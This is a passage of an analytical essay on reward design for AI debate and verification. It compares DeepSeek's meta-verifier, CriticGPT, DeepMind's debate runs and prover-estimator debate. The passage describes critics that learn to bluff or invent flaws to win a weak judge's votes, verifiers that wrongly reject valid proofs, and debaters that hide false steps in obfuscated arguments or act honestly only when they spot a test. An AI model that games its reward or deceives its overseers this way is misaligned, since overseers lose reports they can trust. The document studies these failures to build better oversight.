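A meta-verifier can dismiss a real flaw because the flaw is hard to follow. Under a flat penalty, an accuser that expected this might say nothing. DeepSeek's reward discourages silence by giving zero reward to a verifier that passes a fatally flawed proof. A verifier that is certain of the flaw therefore does better by reporting it than by passing the proof, even if the meta-verifier will probably disagree.

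Doubt changes the calculation. Let p be the verifier's confidence that the proof has the fatal flaw it suspects, and a the chance that the meta-verifier wrongly dismisses a real flaw of that kind. If the proof is otherwise valid, reporting the flaw earns p(1 − a) on average and passing the proof earns 1 − p. The verifier should report the flaw when

p > 1/(2 − a).

With a perfect meta-verifier, the verifier needs to be more than 50% confident that a flaw is real before reporting it. If the meta-verifier dismisses 40% of the real flaws that are hard to show, that threshold rises to 62.5%. These mistakes discourage some legitimate reports, but the effect is fairly small.

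The verifier can also give a proof a low score without naming a flaw. Read literally, the meta-verifier's instructions give 0.5 to an analysis that lists no faults but has a score that implies some, so a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 and names no flaw would collect half the reward. That seems reasonable when the verifier judges a proof to be bad but can't identify the flaw, and it leaves little reason to invent one unless the meta-verifier is very easy to fool. But if the meta-verifier dismisses more than half of the real flaws of some kind, the verifier earns more by lowering the score without reporting those flaws. The score would still be right, but a weaker overseer would lose the explanation needed to check it.

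These rewards depend on having the correct score for each proof. Mathematicians supplied the scores at first, but Shao and colleagues automated the scoring in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier ran several checks on each analysis that reported a fault. An analysis counted as valid if most of its checks supported it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were valid, the proof received that score. If no analysis reporting a fault was valid, the proof received 1. The team say these scores agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

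Here a mistake by the meta-verifier can affect the label. Suppose it confirms a subtle but real flaw in 40% of checks. A majority vote of five independent checks would confirm the flaw only 32% of the time, so voting makes the problem worse. If every vote rejects the flaw, the proof counts as perfect, and training then penalises the next verifier for reporting a real flaw. Analysing the same proof several times reduces this risk, though runs of one model may all reject the same argument for a flaw.

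Voting works better when the mistakes are random. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check each step of a solution 16 times and took the majority verdict. That verdict matched their own judgements on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

To work in a debate, DeepSeek's formula would also need to reward the critic for correctly accepting a solution, as DeepSeek's verifier is rewarded, or penalise it for inventing a flaw. Multiplying by a grade between 0 and 1 can reduce the reward for a bluff but can't make it negative. Suppose DeepMind had multiplied its critic's share of the votes by a meta-verifier's grade. A bluff that swayed two of eight votes would have earned 0 when caught, instead of 0.25. But conceding also earned 0, so if one such bluff in five got past the meta-verifier, bluffing would still have earned 0.05 on average and remained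 the better choice.

DeepSeek also rewarded its proof-writing model for admitting its own faults. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of its self-assessment made up the other 24%. If its proof deserved 0, the model could earn up to 0.24 by correctly explaining why, but nothing by claiming that the proof was sound. In a debate, a similar reward could encourage the accused to concede true accusations.

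### Half the reward for a wrong reason

A meta-verifier is less likely to make mistakes if it can compare each criticism with an expert's notes. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. Experts annotated 888 proofs written by AI models, marking the first fatal error and any minor errors before it. A separate model compared each verifier's criticisms with these notes, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

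The instructions for this comparison define a false positive as a criticism that blames a step the experts did not mark, gives a reason that doesn't match theirs, or relies on something the proof doesn't contain. In the same work's results, "false positive" instead means a flawed proof that a verifier accepts.

Kong and colleagues used the comparison as a reward when they trained their own verifier. The verifier earned 1 for matching the experts without any significant false positives. It earned 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed some minor ones or added a few unimportant false positives. It earned 0.5 if it rejected a flawed proof without finding the fatal error, or relied heavily on false positives, and 0 if its verdict was wrong.

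This penalty is milder than DeepSeek's. A verifier that rejects a flawed proof for an entirely invented reason still gets half the reward. An empty list of errors counts as accepting the proof, so a verifier that can't identify an error has to name one anyway to reject it. If the verifier assigns probability p to the proof being flawed but can't find the flaw, inventing one earns about 0.5p and accepting the proof earns 1 − p, so inventing a flaw earns more when p is above two-thirds.

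The table shows how the verifier changed as the researchers added each part of their method. They tested it on 94 proofs not used in training.

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more difficult proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
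| With repaired, valid proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight checks all accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

When training rewarded the verifier's reasons as well as its verdict, the verifier rejected more of the flawed proofs and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. With only 94 proofs, the difference amounts to a handful of cases, and the table counts verdicts, so it does not directly show how many flaws the verifier invented. But the result is some evidence that a verifier can be penalised for wrong reasons and still get better at detecting real flaws.

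The choice of training proofs had a much larger effect on wrongful rejections. When most of the added proofs were flawed, the verifier learned to reject more proofs overall, including 43% of the valid ones. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs. Wrongful rejections fell to under 19%, with only a small loss in detection. Training a critic mostly on bad solutions may therefore encourage false accusations even if the reward is well designed.

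Existing models often reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. In a detailed count of errors, it rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones. We can't clearly say which record is better without knowing which kind of mistake does more harm.

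GPT-5.5 was too strict in 94 of its 95 wrongful rejections, treating conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. These rejections are false accusations in the sense used for debate, because they wrongly call a proof invalid, but many of them point to something real in the proof. A meta-verifier that checks only whether the omission exists would accept them, so it also has to check whether the omission matters.

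### CriticGPT and the balance between caught and invented bugs

OpenAI had measured this balance for computer code two years earlier. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They asked people to insert bugs into the code and describe them, so the team knew what a good review should find. Other reviewers rated the critiques, and the team used these ratings in training.

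CriticGPT could also write several critiques and choose among them based on a predicted human rating plus a bonus for each passage of code the critique discussed. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, because they could discard some of its mistakes.

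Changing the bonus moved CriticGPT along a trade-off between catching real flaws and inventing false ones, much as raising the penalty for failure does in a debate. Better training or a human filter can improve the trade-off itself. To show which has happened, developers need to report both the rate at which the critic catches real flaws and the rate at which it invents them. A fall in invented flaws alone could mean that the critic has become more accurate or that it reports fewer flaws overall.

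### Rewarding a critic for agreement or for the truth

In preliminary runs at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues gave debaters the option of a draw. Debate then did no better than training the generator with the judge alone, and possibly worse. They report this in a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence against draws in general.

Allowing draws could suppress true objections along with bluffs. Suppose a bluff against a correct solution wins the critic 20% of the votes, and a true but difficult objection to a wrong solution wins 40%. The generator then earns 0.8 for the correct solution and 0.6 for the wrong one, so it has an incentive to give the correct one. If a draw gives each side 0.5, the critic scores more by taking a draw in both cases. It then makes neither the bluff nor the true objection, and the generator loses its incentive because it earns 0.5 for either solution.

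A draw that gives the critic less would work better. If the critic gets 0.25 and the generator 0.75, the critic draws when the solution is correct and objects when it is wrong. The generator then gets 0.75 for a correct solution and 0.6 for a wrong one. This gap is still smaller than before, because the total reward is fixed and the critic's reward for conceding comes out of the generator's. Designers could avoid this by rewarding the critic for a correct concession without reducing the generator's reward, but they would need some way to know that the concession was correct.

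Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to train critics, keeping the generator fixed and trying two rewards. In one version, the critic judged each solution itself and was rewarded for being right. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on new problems. So if a critic built from the same model invents flaws, the cause need not be an inability to recognise correct solutions.

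In the other version, the critic was rewarded when the separate judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and attack wrong ones. A bluff that persuaded the judge to reject a correct solution earned no reward. But the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

If training rewards the critic when the judge reaches the true verdict, a critic that finds a real flaw the judge doesn't understand still earns no more than it would for inventing one. Rewarding the critic for the accuracy of its own verdict avoids this, but gives it no reason to explain the flaw clearly. Combining the two rewards might help, although both require tasks with known answers. Developers would have to hope that a critic trained on such tasks stayed honest on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

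### Asking the critic how confident it is

So far, a critic has had to choose between making an accusation and staying silent. It could instead give the probability that the accusation is true, with a larger penalty for being wrong when it is more confident. The reward then has to be highest, on average, when the critic reports its actual confidence. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Forecasters have long used one, the Brier score, to grade statements such as "there is a 40% chance of rain".

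Let c be the critic's stated confidence, and let x be 1 if the accusation turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. A version of the Brier score that gives zero for silence is

reward = 2cx − c².

If the critic's real confidence is p and it reports c, its expected reward is 2cp − c². This is highest when c equals p, so overstating or understating its confidence lowers its expected reward.

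| Stated confidence | Gain if the accusation is true | Loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the critic in the footbridge case is 40% sure that the generator knew the strain reading was out of date. With a gain of 1 for a true accusation and a flat penalty of 1 for a false one, its expected reward for accusing would be 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so it would say nothing. With the scoring rule, it can make the accusation at 40% confidence, for an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.16, and it loses only 0.16 if it is wrong. A critic that makes an accusation it knows is false loses something at any stated confidence above zero.

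The rule also gives the critic a reason to check whether the accusation is true. If it could find out for certain, its expected reward would rise from 0.16 to 0.4, because it would state 100% when the accusation was true and stay silent when it was false. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.24 in reward to check. For an accusation it already considers 90% likely, checking would add only 0.09.

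DeepSeek's reward does not have this property. It uses the plain difference between two scores, which encourages a verifier to pick the most likely outcome, however uncertain it is. Suppose a verifier estimates that a proof has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw and a 60% chance of being perfect. Before the meta-verifier's grade is applied, scoring the proof 1 earns an average of 0.6, scoring it 0.5 earns 0.5, and scoring it 0 earns 0.4. If the formula used the squared difference, a score of 0.5 would earn 0.75 and become the best of the three. DeepSeek already uses 0.5 for minor errors, so the verifier would need a separate scale to express doubt.

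All of this assumes that somebody eventually finds out whether the accusation was true. If a weak judge decides, the critic learns to state the chance that the judge will believe the accusation. If the judge believes one bluff in five, a bluffing critic does best by claiming 20% confidence, and gains 0.2 × 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.04 on average. This gain is small, but a critic could repeat it many times.

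A small penalty for each accusation would remove the expected gain from bluffing. With a penalty of 0.05, a bluff loses 0.01 on average. If the judge accepts 60% of true accusations about what the generator knew, a critic that is 40% confident in its accusation expects to convince the judge 36% of the time. By reporting that figure, it would still gain about 0.08 after the penalty. The rule can therefore discourage known bluffs while allowing honest but uncertain accusations, even with an imperfect judge. The correct penalty depends on how often the judge accepts bluffs, which can change during training.

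The critic must not gain in some other way from sounding certain. If a confident tone attracts extra votes worth 0.2c, where c is its stated confidence, the critic does best by overstating its real confidence by 10 percentage points. An accusation it knows is false then becomes profitable again at a stated confidence of 10%. Designers would have to separate the reward for honest confidence from the reward for winning votes, or make sure the first outweighs the second. They could score confidence on debates with known answers or planted errors, as long as the critic couldn't recognise those debates.

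### Should overseers simply tolerate false alarms?

Because a withheld accusation leaves no trace, overseers may prefer to let critics say too much and then filter what they say.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied this approach to the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model wrote a solution and tried to improve it. The same model, with different instructions, then looked for critical errors and gaps in the reasoning, with no penalty for reporting flaws that weren't there. In an optional step, it reviewed its list and deleted mistaken complaints. The solver then revised its work. If it disagreed with a complaint, it tried to explain the disputed step more clearly.

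The pipeline accepted a solution only after five checks in a row found no serious problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Without the pipeline, when each model picked the best of 32 attempts, accuracy was between 21.4% and 38.1%. Huang and Yang observed that the checker seldom missed critical errors, and that most of the steps it wrongly called critical still needed some revision, but they did not measure how often it was wrong.

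Requiring a solution to pass five checks filters out most flawed solutions while still letting many correct ones through. If each check independently catches a flaw 60% of the time, a flawed solution passes all five only 1% of the time. If each raises a false alarm 10% of the time, a correct solution passes on its first attempt 59% of the time. Otherwise it goes back for another revision, which takes more computing time, but it may still be accepted.

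Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, go further and reject a proof if any check reports a flaw. In their most efficient version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, to examine the details more closely. They tested this on 1,000 Olympiad solutions graded by people. With GPT-5-mini, the share of valid proofs wrongly rejected rose from 8.3% to 15%, while the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% (calculated from their other figures) to 81.6%.

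They chose this rule over majority voting because a majority vote can suppress correct accusations when only a few checks notice a subtle flaw. If each check has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, a majority of five will report it only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five will find it 83% of the time. However, the stricter rule lets one mistaken check reject a valid proof. If each check has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw, five checks will reject 23% of valid proofs.

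Many of the apparent false alarms were not false. Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of cases in which the models had rejected proofs that the graders considered valid:

| Model | Cases reviewed | No real error | Minor error | Real critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

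For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 supposed false alarms identified a critical error that the human graders had missed, and only 8 were baseless. The sample is small, and the reviewers had an interest in finding that their method worked. Even so, the result suggests a risk in penalising critics by comparing them with expert notes. Kong and colleagues told their meta-verifier to treat the experts' annotations as the truth and not to regrade the proof. If the experts overlooked a subtle flaw, a verifier that found it would lose reward for a correct finding. For the weakest model, 18 of the 20 supposed false alarms were baseless, so the same penalty would mostly have been fair.

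Tolerance is therefore most attractive when the critic is good and has not been rewarded for persuading a weak judge. The checkers in these mathematics pipelines had no opponent, but DeepMind's critic competed against one and learned to produce false alarms that its judge accepted. If a single complaint were enough to reject a solution, that critic could have blocked every correct answer.

Repeated checks also filter out only mistakes that vary from one check to the next. Kong and colleagues' final verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs with one check and 79.4% when eight checks all had to agree. If its mistakes had been independent across checks, the second figure would have been about 19%. The verifier was evidently rejecting the same valid proofs repeatedly, so another vote by the same model would not have corrected those mistakes.

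In DeepSeek's automated labelling, a single verifier analysis can raise a flaw that the others missed, even if only one in ten notices it. The meta-verifier then votes on whether the flaw is real. This works for proofs because, as Shao and colleagues argue, confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. It helps much less with accusations that no one can check, because more votes would only show how many models rate the accusation as plausible.

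## What should a debater pay for a true accusation it cannot prove?

A meta-verifier can check a flaw only if somebody points to one. Sometimes a debater knows that its opponent's argument is wrong but can't tell which step is at fault. It can truthfully say that there is a flaw somewhere, but it can't prove it, and a dishonest debater can make the same accusation against a sound argument.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

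Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported on debates between people about physics problems. They chose judges who passed a test of attentiveness and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. The researchers fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often defend a wrong answer with a long argument containing a fatal error that an equally able opponent couldn't find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

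In the prime-counting example from 2018, the honest debater could always tell which half of the range its opponent had miscounted. This isn't possible for every problem. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography, has smaller prime factors. A quick test shows that it does. A dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent that could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, which is too hard for either debater.

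Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that uses only logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend F, which both debaters know is false. It picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each of which seems about 50% likely to both debaters. It claims that A is true and that A implies F, then supports each of these with two further claims. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so we can work out when each of the four claims fails:

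| Claim | What it supports | False only when |
|---|---|---|
| If B, then A | A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | If A, then F | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then (if A, then F)", then "if A, then F" | If A, then F | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The opponent knows that one is wrong but has a 25% chance of guessing which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting claims in the same way until there are 1,024 of them, with one still false.

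This debater is being deceptive, but the conclusion may be its only lie. It is 99.9% confident in each of the 1,024 claims, so an accuser won't find a step that the debater knew was false.

Sound arguments can look much like flawed ones. One honest argument about the physics problems had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and a mistake in any one of many steps could have undermined it. Checking steps at random hardly helps. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If the judge checks 50 random steps and finds no error, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to about 49%.

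Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscation was possible for every physics question they had been studying, but they don't say how often it succeeded. The value of obfuscation was less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse the judge.

### Why penalties don't solve the problem

Suppose an upheld accusation earns 1 point and the accuser has to name the false step. A debater that can only guess among 1,024 steps will almost always be wrong, so guessing loses points on average if the penalty for a failed accusation is above about 0.001. The debater therefore stays silent, which lets the false argument win.

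A debater could be allowed to say, "There is a flaw, but I can't find it." If the judge then treats the argument as refuted, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, sound argument with that one sentence. If the judge ignores the complaint, a dishonest debater can still win with an obfuscated argument. Penalising the complaint whenever nobody finds the flaw would punish almost every true complaint of this kind along with the false ones.

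Judging an accusation by the accuser's grounds helps in some cases. A debater that has tested whether RSA-2048 is prime has excellent grounds for its accusation, so a probable-cause rule would not penalise it. But Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Marking the accusation as provisional, as Rule 11 allows, helps only if a later investigation can settle it.

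A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could demand support for any passage in the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate was meant to let a judge evaluate much longer arguments by looking at a small part of them.

### A separate debate about whether flaws can be found

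Another reader proposed letting the honest debater start a separate debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. The judge would then have to decide whether a competent debater would have found a flaw if there were one.

This seems to work for RSA-2048. The honest debater can explain that finding factors is extremely difficult, so its failure to find the false claim means little. The proof that the primality test works is much easier to inspect, so nobody finding a mistake in it is good evidence that it is sound. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, partly for this reason.

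The physics problems are harder. Barnes called the proposal the obvious next step but worried that an expert's reasons might be difficult to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but a judge without that experience can't check the feeling. The researchers also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

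The separate debate would also need its own penalty. Without one, a dishonest debater can accuse its opponent of obfuscation whenever it faces a long argument, but a large penalty for failed accusations will keep an honest debater quiet when it has only an expert's intuition. The accused could also defend itself with another obfuscated argument about why its first argument was easy to check.

Designers could instead measure how easy the flaws are to find by copying the argument, planting an error in each copy and counting how many the debaters catch. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the original has a flaw, and the debaters search it without finding one. That probability falls to about 9% if the debaters catch 90% of planted errors, but only to about 49% if they catch 5%.

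A critic might deliberately miss planted errors to make its complaint more believable, so designers would have to reward it for finding them. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a flaw in an argument built to hide it. Neither the separate debate nor this version of it seems to have been tested experimentally.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming a flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* left obfuscated arguments for future work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, then proposed a debate in which the critic never has to say where the flaw is. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In the version revised in July 2026, the debate works like this:

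1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the larger claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
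5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process.
6. At the end, a human judges a small claim directly, and the prover gains or loses by comparing the estimator's probability with that verdict.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds count for more, so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator's mistakes are revealed.

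The four-claim argument shows why this could help. The estimator knows that exactly one claim is false, so it gives each claim a 75% probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of zero. Suppose the prover picks a claim, says that 75% is too low, and the human judges that claim next. The prover gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. The prover therefore gains nothing on average, and the estimator is not penalised on average for truthfully reporting a flaw it can't locate.

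Suppose instead that all four claims are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities to discredit them. Whichever claim the prover picks is true, so the estimator loses 0.25 every time. This scoring penalises only the false accusation, which a flat penalty on unlocated flaws can't do.

The difference shrinks as the argument gets longer. With 1,024 claims, the estimator would give each a probability of 99.9% and would lose only about 0.001 in that round by falsely reporting a flaw. The method therefore works well only for certain kinds of argument.

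### Why the argument has to be stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need arguments to have a property they call stability. Suppose the estimated answer to each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If the conclusion requires all of q smaller claims to be true, ρ equals q.

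Arguments based on many pieces of evidence can do much better. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. Overturning 50 of the 200 would remove the majority. If those 50 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4. It would still be 4 if 2,000 of 3,000 studies supported the drug.

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. If an honest prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable, its expected reward is at least

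1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

whatever the estimator does. If a prover answers correctly with probability P, there is an estimator that limits its expected reward to

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can make smaller by using more computation. Together, these results give the prover a reason to answer correctly.

The second part holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated, so the method errs towards rejecting arguments. The honest prover may lose if the only available defence of a true answer is unstable. In effect, the honest prover takes on some of the burden that a penalty would place on an honest accuser.

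The guarantee is also far from a practical training method. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, it gives the honest prover an average of only 1/4,096 of a point, while the last round alone can be worth up to one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ, which is 1,024 here. If every claim depends on four others that must all be true, the bottom level also has 4⁵ = 1,024 claims, so the method has no advantage over choosing branches at random.

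The theorem's limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each step. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and nearly 17 million for eight. An estimator might need far less computation in practice, but the proof shows only that a suitable one exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers at every step, so developers can't simply run it.

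### Criticism and an early test

Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. Other objections concern how many arguments are stable enough. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the method, that a stable argument exists when there are enough independent pieces of evidence. Somebody still has to establish that the evidence is independent. Three newspaper reports based on one press release, for example, would not qualify.

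In the discussion below the post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had asked for a way to distinguish long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the method solved her original examples. Her objection is strongest for mathematical proofs, where a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might write mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on uncertain evidence.

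The method also assumes that the two debaters have similar abilities. Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which introduces a newer debate method, also describes the earlier result as covering only problems with sufficiently stable breakdowns.

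In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first full test with trained language models, which used questions about long reading passages. They began with a one-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement. In a published transcript, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones.

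Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from them, and say that the failure was not only due to scale. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and they trained the estimator directly on another model's verdicts instead of the game's rewards. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment is evidence that small models struggle to learn the game, but whether a capable estimator could deal with hidden flaws remains untested.

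### A ruling of "not established"

A simpler idea is to let the judge rule that an accusation was "not established", as an alternative to upholding or rejecting it. After that ruling, neither debater would gain or lose anything. Nobody seems to have tried this in AI debate, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

Suppose the judge upholds an accusation with probability u and rejects it with probability v, and otherwise rules that it was not established. With a reward of R for success and a penalty of C for rejection, the accuser expects

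uR − vC.

In the footbridge case, suppose the judge would uphold the charge about the outdated strain reading 20% of the time, reject it 10% of the time and rule it not established 70% of the time. If R and C are both 1, the critic gains 0.1 on average by making the charge. If every charge the judge didn't uphold counted as a failure, the critic would lose 0.6 on average.

The same rule protects bluffs that nobody can check. A judge can look in the appendix and reject the claim that the May inspection never happened, but can rarely reject "there is a flaw somewhere". If the judge upholds 2% of such bluffs and rejects 1%, a critic gains an average of 0.01 per bluff. Training would therefore push critics towards vague accusations, which are also the least useful to overseers.

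As with provisional accusations, a critic could win votes through suspicion alone, even though the ruling was supposed to be neutral. One solution would be to use two judges. The first would rule on the accusations, and the second would decide whether the answer was right without seeing any unproven accusations.

The ruling gives the generator a bad incentive too. If the generator loses nothing when an accusation is not established, an obfuscated argument earns as much as a sound one. Designers could reduce its reward when this happens, say from 1 to 0.7, to encourage arguments that are easier to check. But then a critic could harm an honest generator by complaining about everything. If the critic gained nothing from the reduction, it would have no reason to make false complaints or true ones. Designers therefore need some other way to reward true complaints.

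### Limits, prices and records

One way to restrain vague accusations is to limit how many a critic can make in a debate. A critic that makes 50, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of winning at least one. With a limit of three, the chance is about 6%.

A limit across debates would also make the critic choose its complaints carefully. Suppose it can report an unlocated flaw in 10 of every 100 debates. A dishonest critic can spoil at most 10 sound arguments. If only 5 arguments are obfuscated, an honest critic can report them all. But if the generator learns to obfuscate 30, at least 20 will get through. The generator might also wait until the critic has used up its allowance before obfuscating. Designers could prevent this by letting the critic choose which 10 complaints count after all 100 debates have finished.

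Barnes and Christiano faced a related problem: a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. They solved it by deducting a small part of a debater's score each time it chose which branch of an argument to explore. Such a deduction can also stop an honest debater from searching for a false claim. Finding one false claim among 1,024 takes ten choices between two branches, and a debater that guesses each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. It loses points on average if each deduction is more than about a ten-thousandth of the reward.

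A record of the critic's past accusations looks more promising, because it can show whether the critic's vague complaints are usually right. Designers could include debates with known answers, since an argument for a wrong answer must have a flaw somewhere, even if nobody can find it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such debates contain obfuscated arguments for wrong answers. One critic complains about 90 of these and 45 of the other 900, so 67% of its complaints are right. Another complains about all 1,000 and is right 10% of the time. Neither critic has located a flaw, but a judge has good reason to take the first critic's next complaint seriously and ignore the second's. The 67% figure may slightly understate the first critic's accuracy, since an argument for a correct answer can also contain a flaw.

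Small differences in reliability take more checks to detect. A critic that is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of being right in at least 16 of 20 checks, which would make it look at least 80% reliable. Scoring the critic's stated confidence would make each check more informative. But training changes the critic, so old results may not apply to the current version. Designers would also have to make the critic's reward depend on its record.

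A critic might also learn to be honest only when it recognises a test, or build a good record on easy questions and then bluff on an important one. Designers could reduce these risks by disguising the tests and keeping separate records for different kinds of accusation. These uses of limits and records appear untested in AI debate.

A critic's track record would be hardest to build for accusations of lying, because an answer key shows only which answers are wrong, and debaters told to deceive may just be following instructions. A critic could therefore have an excellent record of detecting wrong answers even if its accusations of lying were little better than guesses.
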